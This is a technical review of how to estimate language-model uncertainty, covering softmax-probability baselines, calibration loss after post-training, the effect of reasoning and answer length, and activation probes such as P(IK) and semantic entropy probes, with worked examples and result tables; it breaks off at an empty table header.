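In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed pattern recognition systems that decline to answer when the top probability is low. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel made the maximum softmax probability (MSP) the usual baseline for neural networks in 2016, when they showed that it tends to be lower for misclassified examples. A year later Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were overconfident, and that temperature scaling removed much of the calibration error.

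In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through post-training, often using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model's calibration was clearly worse after post-training than before.

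Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, attribute the loss to the training objective. Pretraining minimises negative log-likelihood, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Training on a reward for good answers doesn't favour this match. Suppose that, over many questions like the one about Jupiter, the four options are right with probabilities of 0.087, 0.644, 0.032 and 0.237, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that samples its answers with those probabilities earns 0.479 on average, which is the sum of their squares. A model that always prints the most likely option earns 0.644. Training on the reward therefore pushes the top probability towards 1, although the option is still right only 64.4% of the time. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, which limits the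 effect.

This kind of overconfidence doesn't have to spoil the ranking, as long as post-training keeps the top probabilities in the same order.

### Fourteen chat models

Plaut and colleagues tested whether the ranking holds in 14 chat models from 2023 and 2024. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (picking the likely continuation of a text), MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out whom a pronoun refers to). Two phrasings of the instructions brought the total to 599,396 prompts. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

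Most of the models were overconfident, but for the ten most accurate, the MSP still separated right from wrong answers significantly better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, dataset and phrasing. For the other four models, it did so in only 20 of 40.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of maximum logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | 0.517 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | 0.559 |
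| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 0.652 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | – |

(OpenAI's interface returned probabilities but not logits.)

Across the 14 models, accuracy correlated strongly with AUROC (r = 0.83) but not significantly with calibration error (r = −0.21, p = 0.47). Plaut and colleagues conclude that, as models improve under current training methods, their maximum softmax probabilities will get better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones but will not become better calibrated.

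The finding that AUROC rises with accuracy is better supported than the finding that calibration does not improve. With only 14 models, a correlation of −0.21 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration may well improve with accuracy without the study detecting it. The AUROC trend also has large exceptions. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, but their AUROCs differed by 0.16, so accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how well a particular model's MSP works. The paper also says that fine-tuning distorts uncertainty information without erasing it. Because the study tested only chat versions, this claim relies on comparing them with the different, pretrained models that Kadavath and colleagues used.

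The maximum softmax probability (MSP) was worst at separating correct from incorrect answers on WinoGrande, where its average AUROC was 0.579, compared with 0.719 on ARC-Challenge. Average accuracy on WinoGrande was 59.3%, higher than on MMLU, so the questions weren't especially hard to answer. Plaut and colleagues suspect that their deliberately misleading wording caused the low AUROC. GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUROC of 0.777 on WinoGrande.

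### A threshold from twenty labelled questions

If the maximum softmax probability (MSP) were calibrated, we could choose a threshold without any labels. A system that answered only when its MSP was above 0.95 would get at most 5% of those answers wrong. If the MSP is overconfident, choosing the right threshold requires labelled answers, but very few.

Plaut and colleagues gave each model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −c for a wrong answer. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above c/(1+c), which is one half for c = 1 and two thirds for c = 2. They picked the maximum softmax probability (MSP) threshold that scored best on 20 random labelled questions and applied it to the rest, rather than estimating the chance of being right. Scores are points per 100 questions.

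| Model | Always answers, c = 1 | MSP threshold, c = 1 | Always answers, c = 2 | MSP threshold, c = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7 | 17.0 | −29.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 23.5 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 | 38.8 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. Mistral's score rose from −29.4 to −1.5, which is still worse than the 0 it would get by declining every question. The gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo is real, and most of the models gained much more when errors carried a larger penalty. Twenty labels worked almost as well as labels for half of all the questions, while ten worked much worse. Srey and colleagues' probes needed about 128 to 256 labels to become useful.

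### Instructions and the order of the options

Plaut and colleagues tried two prompt phrasings and found no significant difference between them, and adding one worked example to the prompt gave similar results. This is a weak test of prompt wording, because both phrasings asked for a single letter followed by a full stop. A prompt that left the format open would move probability from the letters to other tokens, changing the whole-vocabulary MSP even if the model's preference among the options stayed the same.

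The order of the options can also change the letters-only MSP if the model is biased toward a particular letter. Suppose a model adds 1 to the logit of "A" regardless of that option's content. In the original order, with Mars as A and Jupiter as B, the logits become 2, 3, 0 and 2, and the MSP falls from 0.644 to 0.560. If Mars and Jupiter swap places, Jupiter's logit becomes 4 and the MSP is 0.831. The answer is Jupiter both times, but a threshold of 0.7 would reject it in the original order and accept it after the swap.

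Averaging each option's probability over several orders removes most of this position bias. With four options, four rotations put every option in every position once, but this takes four passes through the model instead of one. A probe on the final hidden state may have the same bias, so a fair comparison would use the same orders for both methods.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what the letter's probability means. Write $r$ for the reasoning. The probability that the model ends up with answer $y$ to question $x$ is a sum over everything it might have written on the way:

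$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

The MSP after one chain of reasoning is only the last factor, computed for the one $r$ that the model sampled. Suppose 60% of a model's chains lead to Jupiter and 40% to Saturn, and each ends with a 0.99 probability on the matching letter. The MSP is 0.99 whichever chain the model writes, while the overall probability of "B" (Jupiter) is about 0.60. The MSP then mainly reflects whether the letter agrees with the reasoning, and gives little evidence about whether the reasoning is right.

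*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of reasoning by running seven models on MMLU twice, once answering directly and once reasoning in at least three steps. All seven became more confident with reasoning, and their confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on all questions and on only those where a model chose the same option both times.

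| Model | Direct, all | Reasoning, all | Direct, same option | Reasoning, same option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

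The last two columns give the cleaner comparison. The answers are the same in both, and so is the accuracy, so any change in ECE must come from the change in confidence. The ECE rose for every model. On all questions, calibration improved for the two OpenAI models because reasoning also corrected some of their mistakes. GPT-4o's Brier score fell from 0.28 to 0.22. For the two Llama models, reasoning more than doubled the ECE.

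Neither ECE nor the Brier score shows whether the ranking got worse. One example from Fu and colleagues suggests that some of the ranking remains. A model reasoned coherently to a wrong option and gave that option's letter a probability of 94%, whereas correct reasoning typically led to more than 99%. If that gap is common, a user could still set a useful threshold, but it would have to lie between 94% and 99%, where small errors matter a lot.

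The increase in confidence was larger in subjects that require reasoning, which seem to be difficult for softmax scores in general. *When An LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* tested answer entropy in Phi-4, Mistral and Qwen models on 14 topics. Entropy predicted errors in biology with an AUROC of 0.73, but in mathematics with only 0.55, close to chance. Fu and colleagues found that reasoning barely changed accuracy in history and moral disputes, and often lowered it, but still considerably raised confidence in wrong answers. Asking for reasoning on such questions therefore makes the MSP worse with little or no gain in accuracy.

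*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that reasoning also makes token probabilities less reliable in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Mei and colleagues tested models trained specifically to reason, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and found them more overconfident the longer they reasoned, especially on questions they got wrong. But the researchers measured the confidence that the models stated in words, so their result doesn't show what happened to the softmax probabilities. Plaut and colleagues found the relation between accuracy and AUROC in models that answered without reasoning first, and it may not hold for models that do reason first.

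### Answers longer than one token

A free-text answer has a probability for every token, and an estimator has to combine them. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the sequence probability is their product. The length-normalised probability is their geometric mean, and perplexity is its inverse:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x), \qquad \bar{P} = P(y \mid x)^{1/L}, \qquad \text{perplexity} = \frac{1}{\bar{P}}$$

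Suppose a model answers with the single token "Jupiter" and gives it a probability of 0.5. The sequence probability and the length-normalised probability are both 0.5. Now suppose it writes a ten-token sentence in which "Jupiter" again has a probability of 0.5 and the other nine tokens have 0.98 each. The sequence probability falls to 0.417 because it is multiplied by the probabilities of the extra tokens, while the length-normalised probability rises to 0.916 because it averages the 0.5 with nine much higher values. Both scores change even though the uncertainty about the planet is the same.

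*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that, in five models, punctuation, formatting, mathematical symbols and digits had higher average certainty than ordinary words. In words split into several tokens, the later tokens also had higher certainty than the first. A long name or a bulleted list can therefore raise an answer's length-normalised score without making the answer more likely to be right.

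Low token probabilities can be just as misleading. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) gives an example in which a model working on a logic puzzle began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of 0.252. "After" had 0.222 and "Now" had 0.173. The choice among these openings probably had nothing to do with the solution.

### Where simple probabilities win and lose

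*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) is the most extensive test of these scores. LM-Polygraph is an open library of many uncertainty methods. In the benchmark, "MSP" stands for maximum sequence probability, not maximum softmax probability. The two are similar on multiple-choice questions, because the answer is little more than a letter.

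Vashurin and colleagues tested 28 uncertainty scores on versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B that had no post-training. They measured how well each score ranked answers with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for a worse than random one. On MMLU, sequence probability scored 0.52 for Stable LM, the best of all 28, and 0.47 for Mistral, 0.01 behind the best. Semantic entropy scored only 0.22 and 0.39, even though it uses several generated answers per question. On TriviaQA, where answers are a few words long, sequence probability scored 0.56 and 0.63. DegMat, which samples several answers and measures how far they agree in meaning, did slightly better, at 0.63 and 0.67.

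The gap grows as the output gets longer. The next table pools results from both models and all seven tasks, which also include mathematics, translation and summarisation.

| Output length in characters | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | DegMat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
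| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Length may not be the whole explanation, because the short and long outputs come mostly from different tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose reference solutions average 129 tokens, sequence probability scored 0.47 for Mistral, almost the same as semantic entropy at 0.48. On summaries of news articles, sequence probability was useless, scoring 0.06 for Mistral and below zero for Stable LM.

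Which method does better also depends on the grader. On Stable LM's translations from German, sequence probability scored 0.50 and DegMat 0.41 under COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. Under AlignScore, DegMat led by 0.31 to 0.11. DegMat uses a model that checks whether one text implies another, and AlignScore uses a similar check, so the two may share some errors. The length table uses AlignScore throughout and may therefore exaggerate DegMat's advantage.

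For long texts, scoring individual claims can be more useful than scoring the whole output. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) does this and tries to ignore the choice of wording. For each token in a claim, a second model judges whether each likely alternative keeps the meaning, contradicts it or does neither. CCP then divides the probability of those that keep the meaning by the total for those that keep or contradict it. If "Jupiter" has a probability of 0.5, "Saturn" 0.2 and "The" 0.3, then "The" is excluded because it does neither, and the score is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. On 2,499 claims from biographies that Mistral wrote, CCP had an AUROC of 0.74 for finding unsupported claims, compared with 0.65 for the plain probability of the claim's tokens. Part of the weakness of token probabilities on free text can therefore be fixed without training a probe.

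Vashurin and colleagues complain that many papers leave out sequence probability and compare their new methods with entropy scores, which are often easier to beat. On MMLU with Stable LM, mean token entropy scored 0.08, so a method scoring 0.30 would look much better than entropy but still be far behind sequence probability, which scored 0.52.

Results for free text are similar on newer models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* compared 21 methods on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the best overall were DegMat and a related score that estimates how many different meanings the sampled answers contain. Its three datasets cover trivia, mathematics and programming, but none is multiple choice, the format in which softmax scores did best in the older benchmark.

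### Getting the probabilities from a commercial model

All of this assumes that the user can see token probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned them for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo when Plaut and colleagues ran their tests, and Fu and colleagues got them for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Temperature scaling over the option letters doesn't require the logits, because each log probability differs from its logit by the same constant, which cancels in the softmax. However, the interface must return a probability for every letter.

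Logits are harder to get from reasoning models. Mei and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the leading closed reasoning models generally gave no access to them, so the team had to ask the models to state their confidence.

A user without token probabilities can approximate them by sampling several answers to the same question and counting how often the most common one appears. When Vashurin and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.57 on TriviaQA but only 0.29 on MMLU. Asking the model to state its confidence worked better on MMLU, scoring up to 0.44.

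## How does a probe read uncertainty from activations?

A softmax score uses the same formula for every model and task, whereas a probe learns its formula from labelled answers. The model stays frozen, so adding a probe never changes the model's answers.

### Fitting a probe

The usual procedure has seven steps.

1. Put some hundreds or thousands of questions to the model and save its answers.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong, using an answer key or a grader.
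3. Save the hidden states at a few token positions, such as the last token of the question and the last token of the answer, for every layer.
4. Split the questions into training, validation and test sets. All answers to the same question go into the same set, because otherwise the probe could score well by recognising the question.
5. Standardise each dimension of the hidden states by subtracting its training-set mean and dividing by its training-set standard deviation.
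6. Fit a regularised logistic regression to the training set for each candidate layer and position.
7. Keep the layer, position and regularisation strength that do best on the validation set, and run that one probe on the test set.

Write $\mathbf{v}_i$ for the standardised hidden state of answer $i$, and let $h_i$ again be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The probe has one weight per dimension, collected in $\mathbf{w}$, and one constant $b$:

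$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i+b)}}$$

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), with $p_i$ as the confidence, plus a penalty on large weights:

$$L(\mathbf{w},b) = \text{NLL}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

The penalty matters because a probe often has more weights than training examples. With Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 labelled answers, some set of weights will almost always separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly in the training set, even if the labels are random. A larger $\lambda$ raises the penalty on such a fit. Standardising makes the penalty apply evenly across dimensions. Without it, a dimension with values 100 times larger would need a weight 100 times smaller for the same effect, so it would barely be penalised.

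When many probes are compared, the best score can also be partly due to chance. Testing five token positions at each layer of a 32-layer model gives 160 candidates. If the validation set has 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the best of the 160 will probably score higher there than it would on new questions. The final score therefore has to come from questions that were not used to choose the probe.

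### The difference between two averages

An even simpler probe takes the average hidden state for right answers, subtracts the average for wrong answers, and scores new answers along the resulting direction. If $\mathbf{m}$ is the midpoint between the two averages, the score is

$$s(\mathbf{v}) = (\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{right}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{wrong}})\cdot(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{m})$$

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions and we had four labelled answers. The correct answers average (5, 2) and the incorrect ones (3, 2), so the direction from the incorrect average to the correct one is (2, 0) and the midpoint between them is (4, 2).

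| Answer | Hidden state | Difference-of-means score | First number minus second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | (3, 0) | −2 | 3 |
| Right | (7, 4) | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | (1, 0) | −6 | 1 |
| Wrong | (5, 4) | 2 | 1 |

The difference-of-means score ranks one right answer below a wrong one, so its AUROC is 0.75, although subtracting the second number from the first would separate the groups perfectly. The two numbers rise and fall together for a reason unrelated to correctness, perhaps answer length. Logistic regression can cancel this shared variation by giving the second number a negative weight. The difference of means gives it zero weight, because its average is the same in both groups.

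A difference-of-means probe has almost nothing to tune, and its two averages are easier to estimate from a few labelled examples than 4,096 weights fitted jointly. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that the direction between the averages generalised as well as other probes for telling true statements from false ones, and that changing the hidden state along it had more effect on the model's output. The probe's score is not a probability, but Platt scaling can turn it into one.

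### Different targets for the same classifier

Two probes with identical formulas can measure different things, depending on their training labels.

| Target | What the probe reads | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness of an answer | A token in or just after the answer | Right-or-wrong marks |
| P(IK), the chance that the model knows the answer | The last token of the question | Share of sampled answers that are right |
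| Truth of a statement | The last token of a statement someone else wrote | True or false |
| Consistency | The same statement with opposite endings | None |
| Semantic entropy | The last token of the question or answer | Spread of meanings among sampled answers |

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". P(IK) predicts the share of a model's answers that are right when it samples repeatedly at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unadjusted. If 15 of 32 sampled answers are right, the target is 0.47. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the model with an extra output layer to predict this share. Later researchers have fitted the same target with a probe on a frozen model.

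P(IK) estimates the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, before the model answers it. Suppose the correct answer is Jupiter, and the model answers Jupiter 60% of the time and Saturn 40%. P(IK) should be 0.6 whichever answer the model gives, while a probe that reads the answer could assign 0.9 to Jupiter and 0.1 to Saturn.

A P(IK) classifier might also learn which questions are hard in general rather than what a particular model knows. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other model's, so the classifier's predictions depended at least partly on what the specific model knew.

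The same team proposed P(True), which needs no classifier. The model proposes an answer, then judges in a second prompt whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the softmax probability of "A". In their tests on models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, P(True) improved with size, and it also improved when the model first saw several of its other sampled answers. Adding worked examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. P(True) is still a softmax score, but it is the probability of a judgment about the answer rather than of the answer itself.

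In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier to predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence was true. The classifier was a small network with three hidden layers instead of a linear probe, and the sentences covered topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. It classified 71% to 83% of them correctly, depending on the language model. The probability a model gave a sentence was related to its truth, but also depended on its length and on how common its words were. The model had not written most of these sentences, so the results can show that activations contain information about truth, but they don't support the title's suggestion that the model was lying.

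Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find truth without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They completed each yes-or-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and normalised the two groups of hidden states separately so that the probe couldn't simply read off the last word. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probe's outputs for the two versions, the loss for one question is

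$$\big(p^+ + p^- - 1\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term of the loss is small when the probe's probabilities for the two versions add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is true. The second is small when one of the probabilities is close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25. On six models and ten datasets, the resulting probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

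Many properties other than truth would satisfy this loss, as Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in 2023. If a prompt mentions that Alice thinks the answer is "Yes", then "Alice agrees" is also true of exactly one version. The loss also can't distinguish a perfect truth detector from one that is always wrong, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves it unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues showed experimentally that such methods can find whatever feature is most prominent, so a probe needs labels to tie it to correctness.

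### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy gives a probe labels without anyone having to mark answers. Farquhar, Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues, who developed it, group the sampled answers with a second model, which puts two answers together if each implies the other. If $N$ answers fall into $K$ groups, and $n_k$ of them are in group $k$, the simplest version is

$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\ln\frac{n_k}{N}$$

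Suppose ten answers to the question about the shortest day come out like this.

| Meaning | Wordings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jupiter | "Jupiter" 3 times, "It's Jupiter" twice, "The planet Jupiter" once | 0.6 |
| Saturn | "Saturn" twice, "It's Saturn" once | 0.3 |
| Earth | "Earth" once | 0.1 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. Counting each distinct wording as a separate answer would give 1.70. For ten answers, semantic entropy ranges from zero, when they all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when they all have different meanings.

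Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained logistic regressions to predict from one hidden state whether semantic entropy is high or low. For each training question, they saved the hidden state from a single greedy answer, sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, and computed the semantic entropy of those ten. They separated high from low entropies at the threshold that minimised the squared distances to the two group averages. Once trained, the probe needs only one generated answer, or none if it uses the hidden state at the last token of the question.

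They tested these probes on five models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, with questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open. The probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. The highest values slightly overstate how well the probes detect uncertainty, because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these have few possible meanings, so a probe can do well by recognising the type of question.

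In a better test, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B TriviaQA questions with and without a passage containing the answer. Adding the passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although none of its training prompts had included such a passage.

Semantic entropy probes and probes trained on correctness labels predicted wrong answers about equally well on familiar datasets. The average difference in AUROC ranged from −0.020 to 0.028, depending on the model and answer length, and most differences were within two standard errors of zero. On datasets not used to train either probe, the semantic entropy probes scored 0.022 to 0.105 higher. Kossen and colleagues think semantic entropy may be easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on outside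 facts and imperfect grading.

The experiments included a softmax baseline, the length-normalised log probability of a single answer, but the differences above are between two kinds of probe and don't show what either adds to softmax. Full semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, still predicted errors on new datasets better than the probes did. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which uses the probes to detect errors in answers based on retrieved documents, estimates that replacing sampling with a probe loses about 10% of precision.

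### The tokens that contain the answer

Most tokens in a long answer have little bearing on whether it is right. In "The planet with the shortest day is Jupiter, the largest in the solar system", only "Jupiter" answers the question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether probes do better when they read activations at such tokens, which they call exact answer tokens.

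Four models answered questions from ten datasets, without examples or a length limit. Most datasets had 10,000 training and 10,000 test questions. Most answers were graded by whether the correct answer appeared before any incorrect one, and refusals were excluded. For each token position, the best layer was chosen on validation data, and the probe was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

The softmax scores included the lowest token probability, computed both over the whole answer and over the exact answer tokens alone. The table gives AUROCs for trivia and for short arithmetic problems.

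| Model and dataset | Lowest probability, whole answer | Lowest probability, exact answer | Probe, end of question | Probe, last token | Probe, exact answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
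| Mistral-7B, Math | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Math | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, Math | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Math | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Choosing the right tokens improves the softmax score as well as the probe. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the best probe in the table beats the whole-answer softmax score by 0.26, but more than half of that gap disappears when the softmax score uses the same tokens as the probe. Comparing a probe on carefully chosen tokens with a softmax average over the whole answer would therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit of probing.

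On TriviaQA, softmax scored as well as the probes for the two models without post-training. For the post-trained "Instruct" versions, softmax scored lower, but the probes scored almost the same. Mistral's accuracy was 63% in both versions, so a change in accuracy doesn't explain this. Post-training seems to have damaged the ranking of the output probabilities while leaving the information in the hidden states mostly intact. On arithmetic, though, the probes were clearly better than softmax for all four models.

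Orgad and colleagues' probe beats every baseline on the two models in their main results but not on all four in their appendix, although they write that it does so "across the board". Besides the near-tie on TriviaQA, the probe did worse than a baseline for Mistral-7B on NLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The mean logit of the exact answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.93, and the best probe had 0.88.

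The probes' largest gains were on Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. Softmax probabilities for the exact answer scored between 0.53 and 0.62, while the probes scored between 0.89 and 0.93. Models make more mistakes on sentences that go against a stereotype, so a probe could predict many errors by recognising those sentences. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe already scored 0.82 at the end of the question. Recognising such sentences is useful for finding errors on Winobias, but it may have little to do with how certain the model is.

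On open questions, they located the exact answer tokens by searching for the reference answer, and asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to extract the answer only if that search failed. Right and wrong answers therefore often went through different procedures, and a probe could learn any systematic difference in where the chosen token falls. A user wouldn't have the reference answer and would need a model to extract every answer. The models did this successfully for 95% to 99% of 1,000 TriviaQA answers, so extraction without the reference answer is feasible, but a rerun with one procedure for all answers would be more convincing. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) avoids extraction by learning which tokens to use while it trains the detector.

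### Easy questions or right answers

A probe can reach a high AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Orgad and colleagues tested whether probes can tell such answers apart by sampling 30 answers per question and letting the probe pick one. On TriviaQA, this raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 63% with greedy decoding to 71%, compared with 67% for taking the most common answer. On arithmetic, its accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, compared with 57% for the most common answer. The method didn't help Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, where the probe had no advantage over softmax. Accuracy there was 62% with the probe, 63% with greedy decoding and 65% with the most common answer.

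In one case, Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked which Welsh town became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. The probe picked Blaenavon. The semantic entropy of those 30 answers is low, at about 0.15, so a method based on disagreement would have treated Caerleon as reliable.

Probes are less reliable on consistent errors, which sampling can't detect. When a model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, the probe picked the right one 53% of the time for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 43% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Another set of probes classified errors on TriviaQA by type. They identified questions on which a model gave many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROCs for questions with a consistent wrong answer were only 0.59 to 0.67.

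### Layers and components

Orgad and colleagues found the best results in the middle and later layers. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy became easier to predict in later layers for short answers, but for whole sentences the best layer was more often in the middle. They suggest that the last layers are used mainly to predict the next token, which in a sentence may be a comma or "the". For their main comparisons they joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, so a probe on Llama-2-7B had 20,480 inputs and only 2,000 training questions. Eusebi and colleagues instead use features of a whole trajectory of hidden states.

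In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of a model produce the information that a P(IK) probe reads. They tested eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a logistic probe on the last layer's activations at the question's last token to predict the share of correct answers. They used 2,048 to 8,192 questions per task and held out 20% for testing.

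One experiment uses causal tracing and runs the model three times. The first run is normal. The second replaces the input vectors for the subject of the question with zeros, which usually stops the model from answering correctly. The third does the same but restores one hidden state from the normal run. If this brings back both the right answer and the probe's confidence, both depend on information in that hidden state.

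If the probe and the model's answer depend on a shared mechanism, restoring a hidden state should move both back by the same fraction. For example, removing the subject from a question might lower the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.1 and the probe's output from 0.8 to 0.4. If restoring one hidden state then brings the probability halfway back, to 0.5, it should also bring the probe's output halfway back, to 0.6. Teplica and colleagues used this rule to predict changes in the answer's probability from changes in the probe's output on 100 questions from CounterFact, a set of simple facts. The rule explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases.

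They also switched off whole attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and whole MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately. Accuracy tended to drop more when the probe's output changed more. This relation was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but it explained a median of only 33% of the variation.

They conclude that the model has no separate mechanism for judging its own certainty, and that confidence comes largely from the parts that produce the answer. This is plausible for factual recall, but the test is biased towards that conclusion. The probe reads the same final vector the model uses to compute its next token, so damage to the answer will often change the probe's input as well. The causal tracing also left out questions on which the model gave the right answer's first token a probability of 0.05 or less. This excludes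 confident mistakes, for which a separate check would be most valuable. Their main experiments don't compare the probe with a softmax score, so they explain where the probe's information comes from but not whether the probe improves on that score.

### Following instructions

Correctness can also mean following instructions. In *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' uncertainty reveals that a response breaks an instruction such as "do not use any commas". They started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check.

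The length of an ordinary response can indicate whether it contains errors, so Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 write correct, completely wrong and subtly wrong responses of similar length. They gave the same responses to four models to judge. They also built a more natural set from several models' responses, without controlling for length. The table compares the linear probe with the best of three softmax scores, which was perplexity for GPT-4's responses and sequence probability for the natural ones.

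| Model | Clear errors: perplexity | Clear errors: stated confidence | Clear errors: probe | Subtle errors: perplexity | Subtle errors: probe | Natural: sequence probability | Natural: probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
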